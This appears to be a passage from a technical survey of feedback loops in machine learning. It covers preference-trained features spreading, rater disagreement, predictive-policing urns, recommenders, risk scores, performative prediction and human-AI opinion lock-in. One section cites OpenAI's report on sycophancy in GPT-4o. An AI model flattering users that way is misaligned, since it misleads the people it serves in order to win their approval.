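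In the first three iterations, training quickly raised the share of answers with the feature towards 100%. The rise was slower in the fourth iteration and had mostly disappeared by the fifth. By then, many of the added pairs had the feature in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so the feature no longer predicted which answer the judge preferred. Answer quality also improved more slowly, because the reward model favoured good answers that had the feature less strongly than before.

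This slowdown depended on the restarts. In the pairwise recursion, an answer that reaches 100% stays there because raters have no alternative to choose. Hahm and colleagues restarted each time from a model that still gave both kinds of answer, and a weaker reward for the feature then produced a smaller increase.

Some training methods preserve an existing preference even when the new data are balanced. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on survey answers typical of US Democrats, Republicans or a mixture of the two. They then trained each version again on new mixtures. A second round of supervised fine-tuning removed the existing preference when 40% to 60% of the new answers were Democratic. With DPO, a balanced mixture changed each model's preference only slightly, and a strongly partisan model needed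 a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral.

They also tested *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several answers from the current model and reinforces those with above-average rewards. In some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture could make certain models neutral. If nearly all of a model's sampled answers are the same, their rewards are too, and GRPO has little to reinforce. Liu and colleagues suggest this as one reason training that ended with GRPO exaggerated imbalances least. It might also explain why GRPO could not undo some strong preferences, although they did not test that directly.

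### Raters who tire of a feature

In the recursion, raters choose A equally often however common it is. If people tire of a phrase they see everywhere, s falls as x rises. Suppose s falls linearly from 0.60 when A is very rare to 0.40 when A is universal. The preference then disappears when A's share is 50%. The slope of the response curve at that point is 0.9, which is below 1, so the share settles there instead of rising to 100%.

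This limit works only if raters notice how common the feature is. A person comparing two answers may enjoy a goblin in one without knowing that thousands of other answers also contain goblins. OpenAI's account describes a single goblin as harmless or even charming, and says the habit became hard to miss only across generations of models. Fatigue should therefore appear sooner in feedback from daily users than in one-off comparisons by many different raters. But long exposure to a model can also change what people prefer, which may strengthen a skew.

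### Disagreement among raters

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default personality cannot suit all of ChatGPT's users, who numbered 500 million a week at the time of the rollback. Disagreement among raters can preserve variety, but only if they have enough answers to choose from. Pairwise comparisons average out their preferences. If 60% of raters always choose A over B and 40% always choose B, then s is 0.60 and B disappears.

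With more candidates, raters in the minority can often find an answer they like. If one randomly chosen rater selects each winner from K candidates, and always picks their favourite answer when it is available, the minority's answer survives as long as the minority makes up more than 1/K of raters. The table shows the share at which the minority's answer settles.

| Candidates | Minority of 20% | Minority of 30% | Minority of 40% |
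|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 12% | 32% |
| 20 | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, prove a more general result for two groups with different rewards when there are very many candidates. If neither group gives much reward to the other's favourites, the model settles on a mixture of both groups' favourites, in proportions close to each group's share of raters. They also show that this mixture is a *weighted Nash bargaining solution*, which maximizes the product of the two groups' gains over their worst outcomes, with each gain raised to the power of that group's share.

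Their experiments support the theory when the groups are the same size. They retrained an image model on CIFAR-10, with each selection rewarding one of two classes, and measured variety by the entropy of the class shares. Entropy is 0 if all images belong to one class and 0.69 if they split evenly between two. With equal groups, it was 1.10, so images from other classes remained too.

With a 30% minority, a mixture in proportion to the groups would have an entropy of 0.61, but the measured entropy was 0.04, so the model had almost completely lost the minority's class. Too few candidates or a reward that did not separate the two classes clearly enough could cause such a loss. Developers therefore cannot assume that a minority's share of the ratings will preserve its share of the outputs.

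Slightly different preferences also fail to preserve variety. When the same researchers moved two groups' favourite points closer together in a simple simulation, the outputs eventually collapsed to a compromise between them. In a GPT-2 experiment with two simulated groups that preferred different answer lengths, the lengths stayed more varied when the groups' preferences were further apart.

The outcome also depends on whether raters choose separately or one after another. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2025) analyses a loop in which a model's owner first selects outputs for training and the public then selects what to share. If the owner and the public share some favourite outputs, only those survive. If they share none, the model ends up producing the owner's favourites, and the public can choose only among them. The owner's advantage follows partly from an assumption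 that each new model exactly reproduces the owner's selection. If both selections had their full effect on every batch, equal and opposite preferences would cancel out.

The paper also proves that when the owner and the public have different favourites, no such loop can simultaneously keep the favourites of both, give owner and public equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting point. For example, in pairwise selection with two equal and opposite groups, the preferences cancel out, so s is 0.5 and neither group has an advantage. But the loop is then neutral copying, so the share of A depends on where it started and on chance.

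## Deployed models that decide which cases are observed

Models that direct police patrols, recommend music or score defendants influence which events get recorded. The records can then become less representative of the world over time, even if the world stays the same and every record is true.

### Patrols as draws from an urn

Predictive policing programs use past crime records to decide where to send officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models such a program as an urn in which each ball is a recorded incident. A district has two areas, A and B, and one officer. Each day the program draws a ball at random to choose where the officer goes, so the probability of choosing an area equals its share of all recorded incidents. The officer discovers an incident with probability λ_A in area A or λ_B in area B. Each discovered incident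 adds a ball to the urn, and if the officer finds nothing, the urn stays as it was. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

Suppose both areas have a 10% chance of an incident per visit. On average, nine patrols out of ten then add no record, but each new record comes from A with a probability equal to A's current share. This is Pólya's urn at a tenth of its usual speed, so A's final share of patrols is random even though the two areas are identical. If the officer instead chose an area each day by tossing a fair coin, the records would converge to an even split.

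When the rates differ, the chance that the next record comes from A is

f(x) = λ_A x / (λ_A x + λ_B(1 − x)),

where x is A's current share. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, this curve is below the diagonal everywhere between 0 and 1. By Renlund's theorem, B's share of patrols then tends to 100%, although B has only 52.4% of the crime.

The theorem does not establish how soon this happens. The two rates differ by a factor of 1.1, as in the earlier example of a filter that passes 55% of A answers and 50% of B answers. If the department keeps every record, B's advantage acts far too slowly to matter in practice, and the first few records have much more effect. If it trains only on recent records, B's share would rise from 50% to 90% after the records had been fully replaced about 23 times.

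### The Oakland simulation and residents' reports

Ensign and colleagues tested the urn with data on drug crime in Oakland, California, which Lum and Isaac had assembled for an earlier simulation. The two areas with the most police records had 609 and 379 past incidents. Based on public health data, they had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 incidents of drug use per day, so the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols. The urn started with one ball for each past incident. After every round, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing, to imitate the limited memory of PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other US cities used at the time.

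During 1,000 simulated days, the first area's share of patrols approached 100%. Ensign and colleagues report similar results when no balls were deleted, but deletion should make the share rise much faster. If noise is ignored, the urn's equation gives the first area about 93% of patrols after 1,000 days with deletion and about 70% without deletion.

Residents also report crimes, and they do so wherever the officer happens to be. Suppose reports have weight w and discoveries have weight 1 − w, and both occur at rates that match the true crime rates. A's long-run share of patrols is then the solution of

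x = λ_A[x + w(1 − x)] / (λ_A[x + w(1 − x)] + λ_B[1 − x + wx]).

The table shows the solution for the two Oakland areas.

| Weight of residents' reports | First area's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 97% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 56.7% |

Ensign and colleagues conclude that reports weaken the feedback without removing it, but at equal weights the remaining error is only about 3 points. The reports themselves could cause a larger error. If residents of one area are less willing to call the police, giving more weight to reports moves patrols towards the skewed share in the reports instead of the true share.

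### Correcting for how often an area is visited

The proposed repair discards some discoveries. If the program sends 90% of patrols to A, the department drops each discovery from A with probability 90% and each one from B with probability 10%. In general, when A's share of patrols is x, a patrol adds a record from A with probability x × λ_A × (1 − x) and one from B with probability (1 − x) × λ_B × x. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so A supplies a fraction λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B) of new records whatever the value of x. The response curve is then a horizontal line at the true share. Because its slope is zero, a chance imbalance in the early records fades as soon as new records outnumber old ones.

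In the Oakland simulation, the repaired urn settled near the correct share. Ensign and colleagues then tried the repair on PredPol's prediction method, retraining it each simulated day on the previous 180 days of records. The predictions varied wildly across 300 one-year runs without the repair. Adding it left some noise, but the predictions then fluctuated around the correct share. The repair changes only the input data, so a police department could apply it without access to the program's code.

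Discarding true records wastes data, so a department could instead keep every discovery and divide its weight by the probability of visiting the area where it was made. Suppose 90 patrols go to area A and 10 to area B, and both areas have an incident rate of 10%. Officers record about nine incidents in A and one in B. Dividing by 0.9 and 0.1 gives a weighted count of 10 for each area. This is *inverse-probability weighting*, which Horvitz and Thompson introduced in 1952 for surveys that sample some people more often than others. Ensign and colleagues point out that their repair is a randomised version of this method. The disadvantage is noise, since one incident in B now counts as much as nine in A.

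Dividing each area's incidents by its number of patrols would have much the same effect. The original loop goes wrong because it uses incident counts as crime rates, so an area looks more dangerous just because officers go there more often.

Both corrections assume that officers discover crime at its true rate. If A and B have the same amount of crime but officers record twice as much of it in A, a model using either correction will estimate that A has twice the crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime, and that their correction might not work under those conditions.

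The corrections also require every area to have some chance of a visit. A lender with a strict cut-off gives applicants below it no chance of a loan, so there are no records of their repayment to reweight. Valdrighi and colleagues construct an example in which everyone the model accepts has the same characteristics and the same outcome. They prove that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model arbitrarily far from the one that complete records would produce, even if the model has no influence on anyone's behaviour.

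People may also disappear from the data because a model serves them badly and they stop using it. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) simulates this by letting each classifier's predictions determine the mix of groups and labels in the next classifier's sample. In one experiment on celebrity photographs, where later models learned from earlier models' labels and images, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared.

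### Recommendations that follow past clicks

Franchini shows that the patrol urn belongs to a wider family with the response curve

f(x) = a x^q / (a x^q + b(1 − x)^q).

For patrols, q is 1, and a and b are the two discovery rates. In a recommender system, a and b can be equal while q varies. *The effect of Collaborative–Filtering based Recommendation Algorithms on Opinion Polarization* (Bellina, Castellano and colleagues, 2023) studies users who repeatedly choose among many items of equal quality. In the simplest case, a user's chance of clicking an item is proportional to their number of past clicks on it, raised to the power q. As with the power rule for two answers, clicks even out if q is below 1 and end up on a single item if q is above 1. At q = 1, each user's clicks follow Pólya's urn.

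Early chance clicks have a large effect at q = 1 because the initial weights are so small. With 500 items, each starts with a weight of 1/499, so the weights sum to about 1. Each click adds 1 to the chosen item's weight, so after a single click the user has about a 50% chance of choosing the same item again.

The full model also recommends what similar users clicked, and a second parameter, α, sets how strongly it favours the most similar users. If q is above 1 and α is below 1, all users converge on the same item. If both are above 1, users in a large system split into groups, each seeing only its own item. With very large α, users have no influence on each other, so three users choosing among ten items all settle on the same one only 1% of the time. The standard algorithm has q = α = 1, which Bellina and colleagues consider a good setting because recommendations are personal but users still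 see many items.

The model was compared with real listening records from last.fm, a music website, covering up to 5,000 users and the 1,000 most popular artists. Most listeners played a few artists very often and many others rarely. Simulations with q = 1 and α near 2 partly reproduced this pattern.

The comparison is weak evidence that recommendations caused the pattern. Bellina and colleagues chose q = 1 because the plays were so unevenly distributed, and they acknowledge that the model leaves out personal taste and the influence of friends. For a single user, Pólya's urn also produces exactly the same records as fixed tastes that vary at random from person to person. A better test would be to change the recommendations for some users and compare their later choices with those of other users.

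### Repeated risk assessments

US courts use risk scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole, and the scores depend partly on a person's criminal record. An early high-risk decision can therefore raise later scores, for example if closer supervision uncovers violations that would otherwise go unrecorded. *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (Laufer, 2020) models each defendant as a separate Pólya urn that starts with one high-risk and one low-risk ball. Each decision draws a ball and adds k more of the same type.

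All defendants start with the same 50% chance of a high-risk decision. With k = 0.1, one such decision raises the chance of another to 52%, and about 93% of defendants end up with a chance between 30% and 70%. With k = 10, one such decision raises the chance of another to 92%, and about four-fifths of defendants end up with a chance below 10% or above 90%. So identical people can receive very different treatment because of a few early random decisions.

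Laufer argues that validation studies miss this effect because they usually assess people once and follow them for a year or two. Laufer also argues that a tiny bias between groups can grow over repeated assessments, but the paper's urn model does not support this. The expected share in a Pólya urn never changes, so if two groups start with average chances of a high-risk decision of 50% and 52%, they stay 2 points apart. The difference in the total number of high-risk decisions grows, but only in proportion to the number of assessments. The gap in rates would grow systematically only if the model had some other feature, such as high-risk decisions affecting future scores more than low-risk ones do.

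Laufer notes that the simulations are purely theoretical. For evidence that such decisions have real effects, Laufer cites a study by Dobbie and colleagues that used the random assignment of judges in Philadelphia and found that detention before trial increased convictions. Because convictions enter the record on which later scores depend, this finding supports one step of the loop, but it does not show how strong the whole loop is.

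### Performative prediction

Patrols and risk scores can also change the events themselves. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general framework that allows for this. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears after an institution deploys a model with parameters θ. In each round, the institution finds the parameters that minimise the average error, or *loss*, on the data from its current model, and then deploys a model with those parameters.

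A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again, which makes it a fixed point of the retraining loop. The word "stable" is slightly misleading, because the definition does not require retraining to move nearby models towards the fixed point.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The three quantities are:

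- ε, the *sensitivity* of the data. If the parameters change by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other.
- γ, the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters change. A sharply curved loss has a well-defined minimum that does not move far when the data change slightly.
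- β, the smoothness of the loss. It limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point or a parameter changes.

If two deployed models are a distance d apart, their data are at most εd apart, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the curvature is at least γ, the minimum moves by at most βεd/γ. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the models converge from every starting point. The factor is an upper limit on the steepness of the response curve, so the condition is a version of the slope test for models with many parameters.

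For models that minimise squared error, γ and β can be equal, which puts the threshold at ε = 1. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) uses the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. If people watch a video for 2 minutes regardless of the prediction, plus b minutes for every predicted minute, the next prediction is 2 + b × the current one.

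| Round | Prediction with b = 0.5 | Prediction with b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 16.25 |
| Long run | 4 | no limit |

Real watch times have limits, which can create several fixed points. Suppose a video lasts 10 minutes, and the average watch time is 1.5 times the prediction minus 2 minutes, but never below 0 or above 10. Predictions of 0, 4 and 10 minutes each produce an average watch time equal to the prediction. With repeated retraining, a starting prediction of 3.9 falls to 0, while one of 4.1 rises to 10. All three fixed points meet the definition of performatively stable, but only 0 and 10 attract nearby predictions, and a small difference in the starting prediction can determine which of them the loop reaches.

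### Strong influence and thresholds

The theorem requires the data to change only gradually with the model, and many real decisions break this condition. If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is above 20%, raising a patient's predicted risk from 19.9% to 20.1% may sharply change the outcome. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice" and cite studies of medicine, education and online search. Those studies provide evidence of how deployed predictions affect outcomes, but do not establish where repeated retraining would lead.

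When the outcome depends on whether the prediction crosses a threshold, there may be no stable model for retraining to reach. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining after an outcome of 1 gives a prediction of 1, which makes the next outcome 0. Retraining after that gives a prediction of 0, so the predictions alternate forever.

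*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) avoids this problem by choosing at random among several models. In the same example, an institution could predict 0.5 half of the time and 0.499 the other half. The outcomes would then split evenly between 0 and 1, and no single prediction would do noticeably better on the resulting data. If the loss is convex, such a mixture exists no matter how strongly or abruptly the predictions affect the data. Farina and Perdomo show how to find one with relatively few deployments, which matters because a platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

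Finding a single stable model can be much harder. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), the problem is PPAD-hard just above the threshold, even with squared error and data that depend linearly on the parameters. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known method that finds it efficiently in general. The difficulty arises when there are many parameters. With only one, a developer could plot the response curve and find where it meets the diagonal.

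Neural networks raise another difficulty because their loss is not convex in their weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the data as depending on the network's predictions instead of its weights. Two networks with different weights but the same predictions then produce the same data.

Hardt also works with predictions, and finds that retraining can recover useful information even when the model's influence is strong. The method adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the loss, which divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. In the watch-time example with b = 1.5, a penalty of δ = 1 makes each new prediction equal to 1 + 0.75 × the current prediction, so the predictions converge to 4 minutes. For a better video, which people would watch for 3 minutes without the prediction's influence, they converge to 6 minutes. These predictions are too low,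 since a prediction of 4 minutes leads people to watch for 8, but they rank the videos correctly.

The ranking can be wrong if the platform's influence varies between videos. Suppose the better video has b = 0.5 because its audience pays less attention to recommendations. With the same penalty, its prediction converges to 2 minutes, below the weaker video's 4. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences, but the simple ranking result requires b to be the same for all videos. The theory also assumes unlimited data in which every kind of video keeps appearing, so it does not address cases that nobody observes.

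Hardt also shows how to measure the influence from three successive models. If their predictions for a video are 0, 2 and 5 minutes, the changes are 2 and 3 minutes, so b = 3/2 = 1.5. This can be done before the loop converges, but only if users' behaviour and the platform's influence stay the same in the meantime.

### Stable predictions and good outcomes

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, but another model might produce data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if its loss on its own data is at least as low as any other model's loss on the data that model produces. They prove that the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data, so the two can be far apart when the model strongly influences its data.

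One of their examples has two equally common groups of people and a yes-or-no outcome. For the first group, the model predicts a probability of 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ. For the second group, the model predicts 0.5 − θ, and the true probability is 0.5 − μ − εθ. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the stable model predicts 64.3% for the first group, and the outcome then happens 64.3% of the time. The optimal model predicts 75%, but the outcome happens only 67.5% of the time. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.225 instead of 0.230) because its predictions make both groups' outcomes more predictable.

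Low prediction error is not always good for the people a model assesses. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank charges higher interest to applicants it considers likely to default, and the higher payments make default more likely. The bank could reduce its prediction error by setting rates that push doubtful borrowers into default.

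## Deployed models that change the people they learn from

A bank's interest rates can change whether a borrower repays, and a chatbot's answers can change what its users believe. If developers train the next model on those users' opinions, they create a loop with three steps: a model learns from people's judgements, their judgements shift towards the model's, and the next model learns from the shifted judgements. Researchers have measured the first two steps, and one study measured both. Nobody seems to have measured the third by retraining a model on the judgements of people it influenced, so theories about where such loops end have to assume it.

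### People who learn a model's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured the first two links together. They showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image network trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65% of new arrays as "more sad".

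A new group of 50 people then did the same task and saw the network's answer after giving their own. They had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time in a baseline without the network. When they could see its answers, they did so 56.3% of the time overall and 61.4% in the last of six blocks. These figures count only the answers people gave before seeing the network's answer to the same array, so people had learned the bias and were not just copying.

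The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time, which is the best single guess when the faces don't help predict the answer.

In one pass through the two links, a bias of 3 points grew to 15 in the network, which then produced a bias of 6 in the new group overall and 11 by the last block. If the next network learned only from this group and both links stayed as strong, the bias would keep growing. There are two reasons to doubt that the links would stay as strong. People in both groups started with a bias towards "more sad" that shrank with practice, and Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the learned bias lasted after people stopped seeing the network's answers.

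Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no clear increase in bias. The label on the answers also mattered. The "more sad" rate in the last block reached only 55% both when participants believed that the network's answers came from a person and when they believed that a person's answers came from an AI.

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. One algorithm overstated the answer by 25 points, and people who worked with it increased their own overestimate from 0.6 points to 2.7. Another 50 people used only this algorithm for five blocks, and their bias rose by 5 points. People adopted between a twelfth and a fifth of the algorithm's bias, a much smaller share than in the experiment with faces. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, so the same kind of learning can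 also correct a bias.

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. When asked for photos of financial managers, it produced white men 85% of the time. After seeing these images, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly.

### Opinions, stereotypes and warnings

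Models can also shift political opinions. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about issues such as standardised testing or voting rights for felons. Some received autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards that side, and most had not noticed the bias. According to Scientific American, attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text, and warning participants about the bias did not reduce the shift.

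A different kind of warning did help in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 people in the United States. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of an economic misconception over three rounds of conversation, and it was less persuasive when they had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party. People's trust in a model can therefore change with what they hear about it, but theories of the loop usually treat it as constant.

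Models can also weaken a bias. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people chose personality traits for men and women with the help of simulated AI advice. Advice that reinforced gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped, and advice that challenged the stereotypes reversed the pattern. The effect was very large, but the researchers designed the advice to be biased, so the result is weak evidence of how much ordinary chatbots influence people.

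*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system matched its racial preferences almost exactly. The commentary adds that such decisions become training data for the next model, but it does not measure this step.

Some evidence from groups points the other way. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which groups of only AI models lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and models kept a better balance of creativity and diversity. It also cites preliminary evidence from Gaubert and colleagues that mixed groups end up less polarised. People's own experience and tastes may counteract some of the model's influence.

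### Evidence counted twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model what could happen if the third link holds. One assistant and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Each round, everyone takes a new, independent and noisy measurement. The users share beliefs with the assistant but not with each other.

A belief consists of an estimate and a weight, which is the number of measurements the estimate seems to be based on. In each round, the weights are

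user's weight = own measurements so far + λ2 × assistant's weight,

assistant's weight = own measurements so far + λ1 × sum of the users' weights.

Each new estimate is an average with these weights, where λ1 and λ2 represent trust. If λ2 is 1, users weight the assistant's evidence as much as their own. If it is 0.1, they count ten of the assistant's measurements as one of their own.

The users mistakenly treat the assistant as an independent source. Its belief already includes their evidence, so they count that evidence twice, and the assistant then learns their inflated belief.

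Suppose there are 100 users and both trust weights are 0.2. If the assistant's belief contains evidence with a weight of 1, each user adds 0.2 of it to their own belief. The assistant then adds 0.2 of what each user took, so the evidence returns with a weight of 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. Two rounds later it has a weight of 16. With trust weights of 0.05, it would return with a weight of 0.25, and all the repeats together would add a third to its original weight.

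In general, the weight of old evidence is multiplied by (N − 1)λ1λ2 every two rounds. The long-run growth factor per round is called the *spectral radius* of the table of trust weights. Here it is √((N − 1)λ1λ2), which equals 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. When it is above 1, the weight of recycled evidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add weight only at a steady rate. The first few rounds then dominate the shared belief, and later measurements can hardly change it, even as everyone becomes more confident.

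Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge to the true value with probability zero if (N − 1)λ1λ2 is above 1, and with probability one if it is 1 or less. They state the published theorem for each person's private average, which must be a slip, since an average of independent measurements approaches the truth whatever people say to each other. The proof in the appendix is about the combined belief, which includes what people learn from one another.

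"False" in this theorem means only that the belief is not exactly right. With 100 users and trust weights of 0.2, the final error under the update rule is typically less than a tenth of the error in a single measurement, because the users' early errors mostly cancel out. The group stops learning and becomes far too confident, but its answer is fairly good. If everyone's early evidence were wrong in the same direction, the locked-in error could be much larger.

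How easy the threshold is to cross depends on whether the assistant trusts each user less as the number of users grows. If it doesn't, and simply adds up their evidence, then with 100 users both trust weights only need to exceed 0.1. If λ1 is instead 1/(N − 1), so that the assistant in effect takes an average, the product is λ2, and users would have to trust the assistant more than themselves to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to discount individual opinions more in larger groups. Nobody has estimated either trust weight for a real chatbot.

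### A simulation with 100 agents

Qiu and colleagues also simulated a loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 agents with opinions taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. In each round, every agent consulted an "authority", also played by GPT-4.1-Nano, and then updated its opinion. The agents' prompts described the authority as an expert, but it drew its views from the agents.

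Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the run on whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her ideals by not retiring, the opinions began in two camps with an average near 0.5 and ended close to 0.9 after 200 rounds.

The prompts included instructions to take an unambiguous stance and not to call an issue complex, which would discourage opinions near the middle and may explain part of this result. The same model also played every agent and the authority, so its leanings could have determined the direction, as they did when Ren and colleagues passed rules and acronyms from one copy of a model to the next. A comparison with an authority that ignored the agents' opinions could separate these effects from those of the feedback.

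The agents also received no new evidence during the simulation, so it shows their opinions converging but doesn't test whether those opinions would resist contrary facts. Qiu and colleagues include such resistance in their definition of lock-in.

### Chat topics after model updates

The same researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends and broader groups towards the root. Their main measure of diversity depends on how broad a group has to be to include two randomly chosen concepts, and ranges from 0 when the concepts are identical to 1 when they are unrelated. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

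Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in users' messages to GPT-4 but rose in their messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell for both models. Diversity also tended to rise with use among light users and fall with use among heavy users. Qiu and colleagues suggest that light users who found the model unhelpful dropped out, and that new users gradually discovered more things to do with it.

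They then tested whether the trend changed when the site switched to a new model version. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches that had enough data. For the last GPT-3.5-turbo update, the results on other measures were less clear, and one showed an upward turn.

A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for language, time and other differences. All six versions linked updates to lower diversity, but only two results were statistically significant. On three of the four measures of moral, political and religious concepts, each update was associated with a fall in diversity of about 0.11 standard deviations, measured against the variation that the analysis left unexplained. The other three estimated falls ranged from almost zero to 0.04.

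These falls in diversity may have causes other than feedback. A new version differs from the old one in style and ability, so people may use it for different tasks. Users may also have moved some kinds of work between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and four months of GPT-4 data are missing. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why diversity fell.

The analysis also does not measure the third link. It tracks the topics people write about, which can narrow without their opinions changing. It does not show what the new versions learned from earlier users. A stronger test would compare updates that included recent user data with updates that did not.

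### Tastes that follow the model

People's tastes can also move towards what a model produces. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, extend the earlier models of selection, in which users' preferences stay fixed. Each round has three steps:

1. As in those models, a user picks one of several candidates. The number τ sets how strongly the user's current tastes affect the choice.
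2. Developers train the next model on a mixture. A fraction η consists of winning outputs, and the rest is *reference data*, which is outside data with a fixed composition.
3. Users' tastes move a fraction β of the way towards the new model's average output.

With two unrelated answers, A and B, and very many candidates, selection multiplies the odds of A by e^(τg), where g is how much more users like A than B. If A's share among the new model's outputs is x, the taste gap then becomes

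new g = (1 − β)g + β(2x − 1).

Suppose there is no reference data, τ is 1, and 80% of outputs are A, but users slightly prefer B, with g = −0.1. If tastes were fixed, B would always replace A. If tastes move 30% of the way each round, A's share drops to 78% in the first round, but users then prefer A, and it eventually replaces B. If tastes move only 1% of the way each round, they change too slowly to stop B from overtaking A after about 35 rounds and eventually replacing it.

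Without reference data, the loop has a fixed point for each kind of output, where the model produces only that kind and users' tastes match it completely. Wei and colleagues say that a kind of output with an initial advantage locks in, but their theorem applies only when that advantage is very large. If the kinds of output have no features in common, the theorem requires the winner to start with more than 87.5% of the model's output and users' tastes to be close to it already.

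Reference data can leave the loop with a single fixed point, so that early accidents don't affect where it eventually settles. In the two-answer case with balanced reference data, it follows from the equations above that this happens exactly when η is below 1/(1 + τ/2). At τ = 5, the value used in most of the experiments, reference data must make up more than 71% of the mixture. If it makes up only half, the loop settles at either 73% A or 27% A, depending on where it started.

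The general theorem by Wei and colleagues is much stricter because it has to hold in the worst case. At τ = 5, it guarantees a single fixed point only if less than one ten-billionth of the training data is synthetic. Even at τ = 1, the limit is about 0.3%. The experiments used at least 10% synthetic data, so the theorem does not explain why those loops were stable.

### Experiments with simulated tastes

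Wei and colleagues tested the loop with an image generator pretrained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A formula simulated the users, and a classifier identified the features of each image. Without reference data, an initial preference for aeroplanes raised their share from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats had the same effect on the share of cats. When 90% of each round's data was reference data from the balanced original collection, the classes stayed close to equal with either preference.

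These runs hardly test the effect of changing tastes. With β = 0.01, tastes can move at most 18% of the way towards the model's output in 20 rounds, so the loop behaves much as it would with fixed preferences. Raising β to 0.3 slowed concentration. Tastes first shifted towards the mixed output, which weakened selection, and then moved back towards aeroplanes as these became more common.

The pattern was similar for text. GPT-2 small was trained on news articles from the AG News collection. After ten rounds with an initial preference for sports and no reference data, over 90% of the stories it wrote were about sports. When the initial preference was for science and technology, that category became dominant instead.

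### Choosing the reference data

Because reference data affect where the loop settles, developers can choose them to protect particular kinds of output. Suppose a developer wants at least 8% of images to be frogs. In the worst case, users never pick a frog, so the reference data must supply the whole 8%. If reference data make up 33% of the mixture, about 24% of the reference data (0.08/0.33) must be frogs. Wei and colleagues express such requirements as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, whose solution gives the cheapest reference data for each possible value of η.

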